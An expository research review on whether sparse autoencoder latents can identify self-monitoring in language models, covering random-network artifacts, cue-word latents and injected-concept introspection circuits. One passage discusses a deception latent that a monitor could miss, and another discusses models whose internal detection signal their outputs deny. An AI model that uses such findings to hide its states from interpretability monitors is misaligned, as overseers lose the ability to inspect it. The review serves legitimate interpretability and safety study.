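An SAE is trained to compress activations, and its loss doesn't depend on whether later layers use the directions it finds. Similar passages usually produce similar activations, so patterns in the text also appear in the activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for something common in the text even if the network doesn't use it.

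Suppose a network converts a city's name into a latitude and a longitude, and its later layers calculate distances from those two numbers alone. If the text keeps mentioning the same few hundred cities, a large enough SAE would probably learn a latent for Paris and another for Cairo. Their labels would be accurate, but the later layers would be using only the coordinates. The problem is presumably milder in a large language model, which represents so many other things that the dictionary has less room for this kind of detail.

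The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a similar example, in which a model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia and an SAE is trained on that model's activations on text that includes it. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model never had a reason to represent it. The SAE would then add a concept that the model may not have, which is a different problem from missing a concept because the SAE's training text lacks it.

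*stefanhex's shortform* reports a test of k-means clustering, a much simpler method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average. It explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. stefanhex doesn't treat this as evidence for or against SAEs, but it shows that grouping similar activations is enough to explain most of the variance, without splitting them into features.

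### SAEs trained on networks with random weights

One way to test the worry is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in work with the later title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

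- Initial weights: the model as it was before any training.
- Full randomization: random numbers replace all the weights, with the same average and variance as in each of the trained model's weight matrices.
- Partial randomization: the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- Noise control: the model keeps its trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears, so the activations contain no consistent information about the text.

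Heap and colleagues labeled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the three random networks were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Sample latents from the largest trained model had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.99, while those from the control's early layers were close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.57. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

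A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the input vector for a token is $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $z$ lists the properties of the text, most of them absent, $D$ contains a direction for each property, and $\epsilon$ is a little noise. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\epsilon$$

The list $z$ hasn't changed, so it is as sparse as before. Only the directions are different, and an SAE can learn the new ones. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can make its input look sparser than it was, even if the input is pure noise. They don't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

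#### What random networks lack

The latents from random networks were simpler than those from trained models. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each latent's activity across the different tokens in its strongest examples, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. Average entropy stayed low in random networks but rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Trained models also had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, whereas in random networks, latents that responded to a wider spread of tokens generally had worse labels.

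Bricken and colleagues had seen much the same in 2023, when they randomized the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Average label scores hide this difference because single-token latents are the easiest to label. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from randomized ones.

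In one sample from a fully randomized network, the strongest examples for a latent were all the token "Stark", from Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The automatic label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A language model writing such labels could easily make the same mistake with a latent that responds only to the token "feel", and label it as representing inner experience.

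This suggests checking a self-related latent by training another SAE on a randomized copy of the same model. If that SAE has a latent with similar examples and a similar label, the text alone is enough to produce one like it. The trained model might still do more with the same words than the random one, so a match would weaken the label as evidence of monitoring but wouldn't show that monitoring is absent.

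### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines that keep the trained language model but restrict what the SAE can learn. A frozen decoder keeps the latents' directions at their random starting values, but the SAE still learns when to activate them. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. A frozen encoder keeps the random starting patterns that activate the latents, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

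The table gives results for Batch TopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. Probing accuracy shows how well the best single latent detects a concept such as sentiment or a person's profession, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

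| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels were about as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). The frozen encoder did worse, but about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. Some of the baselines' latents had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

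Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which slightly overstates how well the baselines did. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is the direction of a real feature perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

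$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the real feature. A limit of 0.95 is stricter because it reduces the largest possible similarity to about 0.31. At that limit, probing accuracy was 0.637 and the editing score was 0.681, so both held up fairly well even with little room to learn.

A label score of 0.88 for a self-related latent is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the results on each measure separately.

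#### How many true features SAEs recover

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, but explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

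These percentages may not apply to language models. The artificial features were independent, and nobody knows whether real models pack 32 features into each dimension. TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations, where its frozen versions again performed almost as well as the trained one. However, the preference for common features agrees with Templeton and colleagues' results on rare concepts.

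### Cue words and reasoning latents

Even a latent that the model uses may represent a word rather than the process a researcher has in mind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tested this for latents that supposedly represent reasoning.

Researchers usually find such latents by contrastive selection, which means comparing activity on two sets of text. Ma and colleagues used worked solutions and other explicit reasoning for one set and ordinary web text for the other. They took each latent's highest activity in each passage and calculated

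$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. They selected the 100 latents with the largest $d_i$ in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. These latents separated the two sets reasonably well, but the sets also differ in vocabulary. Written reasoning contains a lot of "wait", "but" and "let".

#### Inserting the words

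Ma and colleagues next found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If a latent represented reasoning, adding three scattered words to a news story shouldn't activate it. They also inserted short phrases, and words along with the context that usually precedes them.

Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the selected latents became more active. Ma and colleagues counted effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and classified each latent by its strongest response to any type of insertion. In their main experiments, 23 to 66% of the latents showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8). Vocabulary therefore explains many of these latents well, but not all.

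#### Writing counterexamples

For latents that the inserted words did not activate, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Given the latent's strongest examples, the model proposed what the latent might be detecting. It then wrote text that fit the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to remove the pattern while keeping their content. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half its maximum on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had produced at least three counterexamples of each kind.

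None of the 248 latents tested this way met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out". Others activated on the formal style of textbook problems, as in "We are given".

This test is demanding because absorption and splitting can make a latent for a real property inactive on some paraphrases, and a language model has ten rounds to find them. Running the same procedure on latents for something simple, such as French text, would show how often they pass. The models were also processing written solutions from existing datasets, not solving the problems themselves. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Their result is therefore evidence against interpreting individual latents as reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether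 the model represents reasoning at all.

#### Why sparsity favors cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the cue better than the process. They describe an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and is spread randomly over many other directions. They assume a perfect dictionary with one latent for each direction. The L1 penalty then reduces every latent's activity by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that would fall below zero.

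Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The cue's latent falls from 1 to 0.75. Without the penalty, the other latents would typically have an activity of about 0.1 each, so the penalty sets nearly all of them to zero. The reconstruction keeps 56% of the cue's squared length but only about 0.2% of the rest's, although the two parts started at about the same size.

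The model is deliberately simple, and a real SAE could learn latents for common combinations within $g$. But the same thing could happen to a self-monitoring signal. A language model's confusion might take one form in algebra and another in history, and "wait" might follow both. The dictionary could then have a clear latent for "wait" but capture very little of the confusion.

### Answerability latents

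Answerability, or whether a model can answer a question, is closer to self-monitoring than written reasoning is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that track answerability in the chat version of Gemma 2. They searched with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs questions with passages, some of which don't contain the answer. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a probe about 90%.

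Heindrich and colleagues then tested the same latents and probe on four other datasets, which contained short passages like those in SQuAD, yes/no questions about a passage, equations that could contain an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a real or invented celebrity. In the later of the two layers they studied, several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on the short passages. Some also did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on the yes/no questions.

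So neither method was reliably better outside the data used to choose it. More worryingly, the SQuAD search missed latents in the earlier layer's dictionary that worked well on the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities. Combining several of the selected latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent on the other datasets. The SQuAD results would therefore have been poor grounds for concluding that the dictionary had no general latent for answerability.

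Searching several datasets at once is an obvious remedy. Ferrando and colleagues did something like this with four types of entity, which may be one reason their known-entity latents generalized.

The datasets also test different things. Whether a passage contains a birth date and whether an equation defines all its variables are both facts about the text. A latent for "the requested information is missing" could track both without representing anything about the model. Only the celebrity questions clearly depend on what the model has learned, and a latent for unfamiliar names would be enough to track even those.

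### How words about minds can imitate self-monitoring

Training text includes fiction about AI and many passages in which people describe their own minds, in sources such as diaries, advice columns and support forums. Chat logs also repeat phrases such as "as an AI" thousands of times. These patterns are common enough that an SAE can learn coherent latents for "I", "feel" and "as an AI", with high label scores, even if the network does not monitor itself.

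Contrastive selection would make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher compares a chatbot's answers about its feelings with ordinary web text and ranks the latents by $d_i$. The highest-ranked latents would probably respond to the same cue words, because those words most obviously separate the two sets. A latent for some internal state could rank much lower if that state also occurred while the model processed ordinary text. Selecting latents by their labels, as Berg and colleagues apparently did for deception and roleplay, has a similar weakness. Inserting cue words into unrelated text would be a useful test of those latents.

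### A matched test set

Detecting self-monitoring requires text in which the words and the model's state vary independently. The table shows what we would expect from three kinds of latent, with failure to recall a fact as the state.

| Test material | Latent for mental words | Latent for AI themes | Latent for failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person writing by people about their feelings | High | Low | Low |
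| Fiction about conscious machines | High | High | Low |
| Plain quiz questions the model can't answer | Low | Low | High |
| Similar questions it can answer | Low | Low | Low |

The quiz questions shouldn't mention minds, AI or uncertainty. For example, one might ask for the birthplace of a nineteenth-century chemist and require a one-word answer. Researchers should record the activations before the model answers, so that its own words can't provide a cue. They should also ask each question in several wordings, and count a fact as known only if the model is consistently right.

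Each question the model can't answer needs a matching question that it can answer. The two should be about the same subject, have similar wording and involve names that are about equally common in text. Otherwise a latent that detects obscure names would look like one that tracks whether the model can answer.

Even well-matched questions may differ in ways that nobody notices, so researchers could use two models that know different facts. For example, model A might know where one chemist was born but not another, while model B knows only the second chemist's birthplace. If a latent in model A is active on the questions A fails and inactive on those only B fails, the general difficulty of the questions can't easily explain this pattern.

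Adding mental vocabulary to half of the quiz questions would show how much each factor matters. One might begin, "I feel curious about this." Let $a_0$ be the latent's average activity on plain questions the model can answer, $a_S$ on plain questions it can't, $a_W$ on answerable questions with the added words, and $a_{SW}$ on unanswerable questions with them. Then

$$\text{effect of the state} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_S - a_0) + (a_{SW} - a_W)\big]$$

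$$\text{effect of the words} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_W - a_0) + (a_{SW} - a_S)\big]$$

If the four averages are 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.2, the effect of the state is 0.15 and the effect of the words is 1.85. This latent responds mostly to vocabulary, though an automatic labeller could easily call it "admissions of uncertainty".

A latent that fails this test may still capture part of a real signal, so researchers should run the same comparison on groups of latents and on a probe before concluding that the model lacks one.

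### Whether the model uses a latent shaped by the text

A defender of SAEs could reply that a latent can reflect the text and still be one the model uses. Language models learn by predicting text, so a pattern common enough to get a latent was often useful to the model too. stefanhex accepts that a model is likely to use concepts that are common in its training data, but doubts that the concepts it uses match the common ones exactly.

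Experiments that disturb a model's activations provide some support for the reply. stefanhex reports that models respond somewhat differently to changes along SAE decoder directions than to changes along random directions or principal components. The researchers measured this difference with an exponent, which would be 2 if the model responded to all directions alike and came out at 2.3. stefanhex suspects that true features would have an even higher exponent, but warns that searching directly for high-scoring directions produces pathological ones. The result suggests that SAE directions are not arbitrary to the model's computation, but it doesn't establish that the model uses any particular self-related latent.

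*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a stricter test, in which someone must distinguish five real latents from five invented directions with similar properties by examining the model, without access to the dataset. If the model uses the real latents, its weights should show some adjustment to their directions.

The model also has to use the latent outside the text that produced it. The same post describes a hypothetical SAE that learns a latent for strategic deception from a model playing Civilization and Risk. The model might instead rely on a broader representation of power dynamics that happened to produce similar activations whenever deception occurred in those games. In that case, someone monitoring the latent would miss deception elsewhere.

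The most direct test of whether a latent tracks failed recall would be to remove it while the model answers the plain quiz questions. If the model then guesses more often on questions it would otherwise have declined, and removing equally active latents for other subjects has no such effect, the latent contributes to the decision to decline. An effect on text that contains the cue words would be much weaker evidence, because a model can use a latent for "I" to predict that the next word is "am" without monitoring itself.

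## Introspection circuits traced with sparse dictionaries

The most detailed search for a self-monitoring mechanism started from a model's ability to do a task rather than from dictionary labels. In the injected-concept task, which Lindsey developed for Claude, researchers alter a model's activations without changing the text and ask whether it detects the change. They know the correct answer on every trial, which they wouldn't if they asked a model about its feelings. They can then look for the latents that contribute to correct answers.

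### The injected-concept task

To get a vector for a concept $c$, such as bread, researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activation $h_c$ at the last token in one layer. They then subtract $\bar{h}$, the average activation when other words replace "bread" in the prompt, to get the vector $v_c = h_c - \bar{h}$. Finally, they steer the model with $v_c$ at strength $\alpha$ while it answers a different question.

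The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" about particular words and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A second language model grades the answers.

The detection rate means little unless the false positive rate (the share of trials without an injection in which the model reports one) is low, because a model that always said "yes" would detect every injection. Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because it isn't surprising that a model says "bread" after someone adds a bread vector in a late layer.

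The 20% success rate for Claude Opus 4.1 counts only trials in which the model both reported a thought and named the right concept. The model detected random vectors less often, in only 9 of 100 trials even at four times the usual strength.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's activations, so Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials each. Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections on average and gave no false positives.

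Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected garlic every time and trees 97% of the time, but never silk, mirrors or irony. In one irony trial, it denied detecting anything, then said it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke. The absence of false positives depended on the trial number in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 10. With "Trial 30" in the prompt, Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

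### Gates that promote "No"

Macar and colleagues first looked for the layers that detection depends on by setting each MLP's output, one at a time, to its average value without an injection. Doing this at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single attention head or attention layer seemed critical.

They then used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the 24 layers after the injection, which have about 262,000 latents each, or more than 6 million in total. They scored each latent $j$ by how strongly it pushed the answer toward "Yes" rather than "No":

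$$a_j = f_j\; d_j \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

Here $f_j$ is the latent's activity, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the directions that raise the scores of the two words. Macar and colleagues took the 200 latents with the most negative scores and called them gates. Many gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger.

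In their main test, which they call ablating the gates, Macar and colleagues returned the gates to the activity they have without an injection, rather than setting them to zero. This restored the push toward "No", and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' activity from an injected run into a normal one, Gemma reported injected thoughts that weren't there in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore have a large effect on the answer but don't account for all of it.

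Even with the gates restored, Gemma could still often name the concept. When Macar and colleagues began its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it named the right concept 57.7% of the time normally and 46.2% with the gates restored. Detecting an injected concept and naming it apparently rely on largely different parts of the network.

Macar and colleagues ran the same test on the 200 latents that most strongly promote "Yes", the obvious candidates for this mechanism, and found no measurable effect on detection.

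### Evidence carriers

A gate's activity forms an upside-down V. It falls when researchers add a concept vector and also when they subtract it. A single latent that reads the injected vector directly can't do this. If the latent computes $b + w \cdot x$ before its threshold, adding $\alpha v$ changes the result by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, so a vector that lowers it in one direction raises it in the other. With two latents in between, one for each direction, the gate can compute

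$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\alpha) = 1 - |\alpha|$$

Macar and colleagues therefore searched earlier layers for latents that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each one contributes very little.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
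|---|---|---|
| Return up to 200 gates to normal in injected runs | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' injected activity into normal runs | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Return 441,000 carriers to normal in injected runs | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy the carriers' injected activity into normal runs | 0% | about 10.5% |

The carrier results are weaker evidence than the gate results. The 441,000 carriers are about 7% of the latents in these layers, and Macar and colleagues chose them because they respond to injections. Returning all of them to normal undoes much of what the injection did, so we should expect detection to fall whatever the mechanism is.

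Macar and colleagues ran a more specific test on the most important gate, in layer 45. When they returned its carriers to normal during an injection, the gate's activity roughly doubled. Doing the same with latents only weakly connected to the gate made little difference. This pattern held for concepts that Gemma usually detects and for some that it never does, which supports the claim that the carriers suppress the gate.

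Macar and colleagues also tried to predict how often Gemma would detect each concept. A linear model that used 4,500 latents from the layers after the injection explained 62.4% of the variance between concepts. The concept vectors themselves explained 44.4%, and their projections onto a single direction explained 30.9%. That direction is the average difference between the vectors for concepts that Gemma detects more often and those it detects less often. These results suggest that the later layers do some nonlinear processing of the injected vector. But we would also expect those layers to predict detection better because they are closer to the answer.

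### What the transcoders leave out

Transcoders have reconstruction errors too. Macar and colleagues limited the damage by never replacing an MLP's output with its reconstruction. To change a latent's activity from $F$ to $T$, they added

$$\Delta = (T - F)\,d$$

to the MLP's real output, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. Everything else in the output stayed as it was, including the part the transcoder fails to reproduce. The effects in the table therefore don't depend on an accurate reconstruction.

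It is still unclear how much of the mechanism the dictionary misses. In a separate analysis, Macar and colleagues divided the effect of an injection among the latents and an error term, but they don't report the error term's size. Some of the detection that remained after they restored the gates could have passed through the error term, or through gates outside the top 200.

### What assistant training changes

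The base version of Gemma, before Google trained it as an assistant, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected. The upside-down V in the main gate's activity was also much weaker, which suggests that assistant training develops the gating mechanism.

Macar and colleagues compared gates in the base and assistant models using transcoders trained on the assistant model. These dictionaries may describe the base model less well, so the pattern could look weaker there than it is. However, when they replaced whole MLP outputs, which doesn't require a dictionary, layer 45 also showed no special role in the base model.

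In tests of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B at different stages of training, the model could not distinguish injected trials from normal ones after training on example answers alone. It began to distinguish them after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Preference data about a single subject, such as science or code, produced some of the effect.

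An experiment on a closely related model is evidence that base models have the underlying information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which had changed. With the best settings, the base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Preference training may therefore mainly teach a model when to say "No", and the gates fit that description well.

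### What the labels would have shown

Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each latent based on its 20 strongest examples. The main gate's label was "Tokens preceding emphatic 'no' responses", and its examples included "can't say no" and "a strict no-no". Another important gate was active before "no" in stock phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". Some carriers had labels related to the injected subject, such as geological terms for granite or astronomy for constellations. Other carriers responded to interjections and informal transitions.

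None of these labels refers to introspection, the model or its internal state. Searching the labels for such words would have missed both parts of the circuit, and someone who saw the labels first would have had little reason to test those latents. This is the best example so far of a missed mechanism, because the dictionary contains the relevant latents but their labels describe something else.

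The labels are still defensible. A gate probably helps Gemma produce "no" in ordinary text, and it seems to represent a default answer rather than a state of the network. A carrier for geology represents geology. If Gemma represents the fact that its activations are unusual, that information is spread over many carriers or present only in their combined effect on the gates, so no single latent in this circuit would count as a self-monitoring feature.

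Macar and colleagues found a hint of a more explicit signal. They took the average difference in layer 45 between concepts that Gemma usually detects and concepts it usually misses, then steered Gemma with that direction while it answered ordinary questions. Its answers became more assertive and expressed more surprise. A direction computed the same way from layer 37, where they injected the concepts, made the answers more assertive but did not make them express more surprise. The later layers may therefore add something like a signal of novelty, though surprised wording is only indirect evidence of one.

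### A similar division among attention heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its latents may not match the model's computation. They instead studied attention heads in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

Zou and colleagues use prompts with ten labeled tokens and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label or with "none". They read the answer from the model's scores for the first token of its response, so no second model has to grade it. On average, the three models named the right position in 44 to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of trials without one. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials.

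In each model, Zou and colleagues found 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position the model reports. To separate the two roles, they copied the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models reported the position used for the router heads in 38 to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads in 3 to 5%.

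This resembles the Gemma 3 27B result in that one part of the network controls whether the model reports and another supplies the content. But the circuits differ, since Macar and colleagues found that MLPs mattered more than any individual head. The tasks could explain the difference. Only attention can carry information from an injected token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. In the original task, the injection also affects the answer's tokens, so the MLPs can respond to it there. Zou and colleagues didn't study how MLPs process the signal.

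### Detection that the output denies

A model can also carry a signal of an injection and still answer "no". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model therefore had to rely on what it had stored from the first turn. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

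They then used the logit lens (a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens), which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose substantially from about layer 48 of 64, reached nearly 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. An investigator who read only the output would have concluded that the model had detected nothing.

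When the prompt included a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but to only 0.8% without one. The same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A negative result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Training to refuse requests may explain some of the denials. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusal from Gemma 3 27B and injected concepts at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. Gemma's gates can't simply be refusal latents, because their activity followed the same pattern after they removed the refusal direction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to the late suppression in Qwen, but they haven't tested whether Qwen has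 similar latents.

### Self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B

McKenzie and colleagues linked 26 latents in Llama 3.3 70B to restarts, in which the model interrupts its answer and tries again. In one example, they asked the model how to calculate probability while steering it with a latent for body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer. About 7.4% of steered answers contained a restart, compared with none of 7,892 answers without steering.

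McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model restarts because it notices a disturbance inside itself. They took the off-topic text the steered model had written and gave it to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched test, so the text alone is enough to trigger a restart. By Lindsey's internality criterion, the restart therefore isn't evidence of introspection, even though the latents contribute to it.

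The recovery after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the rest of the answer while the steering continued. The score averaged 8.7 without any helpful text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. So on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The other half could come from an internal mechanism that counteracts the steering, or the model's own correction could be more helpful context than the substituted passage.

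### A general bias toward "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting the Disturbance* that injections could explain results from yes-or-no questions by shifting a model toward affirmative words in general. Victor Godet found such a shift in Mistral 22B, according to Macar and colleagues. Injections affected the model's answers to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 about as much as its answers to the question about injected thoughts.

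Lindsey tested whether injections make Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes in general by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injections did not produce more affirmative answers. In Gemma, the latents that most promoted "Yes" had no effect on detection. Macar and colleagues also injected the difference between two concept vectors and, separately, its negative. If detection depended on a single direction that favors "yes", Gemma could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs made from concepts it usually detects.

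Questions about position avoid the problem more directly, because a bias toward "yes" doesn't help a model choose the right sentence or token. Such a bias alone therefore can't explain the successes that Zou and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues report.

A narrower version of the objection is still plausible. An injection may weaken a model's uncertain denials in general, which could explain some of the effect in yes-or-no tasks. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections barely changed the probability of "yes" on questions with clear factual answers, but raised it by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the question about injected thoughts was 39.1 points. Researchers could test this objection by checking whether copying the gates' injected activity also changes Gemma's answers to unrelated questions that it would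 normally answer with an uncertain "no".

### Anomaly detection without self-representation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the injected-concept task requires information from inside the network, but object that it doesn't require the network to represent its own states. A simple rule that reported an alteration whenever the activation vector was unusually long would often be right, without monitoring the vector as a state of its own.

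In the usual design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any injection. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. This suggests that the models were detecting something unusual, whatever its source.

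Some simple versions of such a rule don't fit the data. Longer concept vectors were no easier for Gemma to detect, and the models in Zou and colleagues' task scored below chance with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. But Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as an anomaly detector. The circuit's complexity doesn't resolve Singh and colleagues' objection, because a complicated detector of unusual activity doesn't have to represent that activity as the network's own.

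Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspective access if the report depends on the change, the causal path is internal, and the answer doesn't just translate the change into words. Lindsey's fourth criterion is similarly permissive, since a model can meet it by representing only that a thought is unusual in its context. So the disagreement is partly about definitions. The Gemma circuit is a reasonable candidate for self-monitoring under the weaker definition, because it responds to disturbances across many unrelated concepts and affects the answer, but there is no good evidence yet that it meets the stronger one.

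Measuring the gates and carriers on Singh and colleagues' misleading prompts would help show what the circuit responds to. If the gates fell as much as they do after an injection, the circuit would be responding to unusual content in general. If they stayed active, it would be distinguishing between disturbances and text, even if the model's answers did not.

Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in the model's training, it was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. An injection evidently leaves an easily read trace, so a model that learns to report it may not have any wider access to its own computation. The injected vectors were also four times as long as a typical activation,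 and subtler internal changes may leave much fainter traces.

### An artificial task

No one injects vectors into a model during ordinary training, so the circuit must have developed for some other purpose or as a side effect. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit may not be involved in other kinds of introspection.

One of their experiments suggests that getting better at this task doesn't improve performance on others. They trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without any false positives. With the vector, Gemma recognized 16.1% of the answers that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%, and it was no better overall at spotting false statements. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive about this kind of question without making it better informed about itself, although broader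 training might have wider effects.

The best reply comes from a task closer to ordinary use. Lindsey prefilled Claude's answer with the word "bread", which made no sense in context, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude must have used information about its earlier internal state to decide whether the answer was its own.

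A check like this would be useful in real conversations, where people sometimes edit a model's earlier answers. But the evidence for it still depends on an injection, which worked best at an earlier layer than in the injected-thought task. Claude may therefore have several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect itself, which Lindsey considers the most prosaic explanation. If so, finding the latents for one mechanism would reveal little about the others.

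## Tests that tell a self-monitoring feature from an artifact

Researchers who search a dictionary for self-monitoring latents can't check their results against known answers, as they can in the injected-concept experiments. Genuine self-monitoring latents are also probably rare, so most of the latents the search finds are likely to be spurious.

### Why most finds are likely to be spurious

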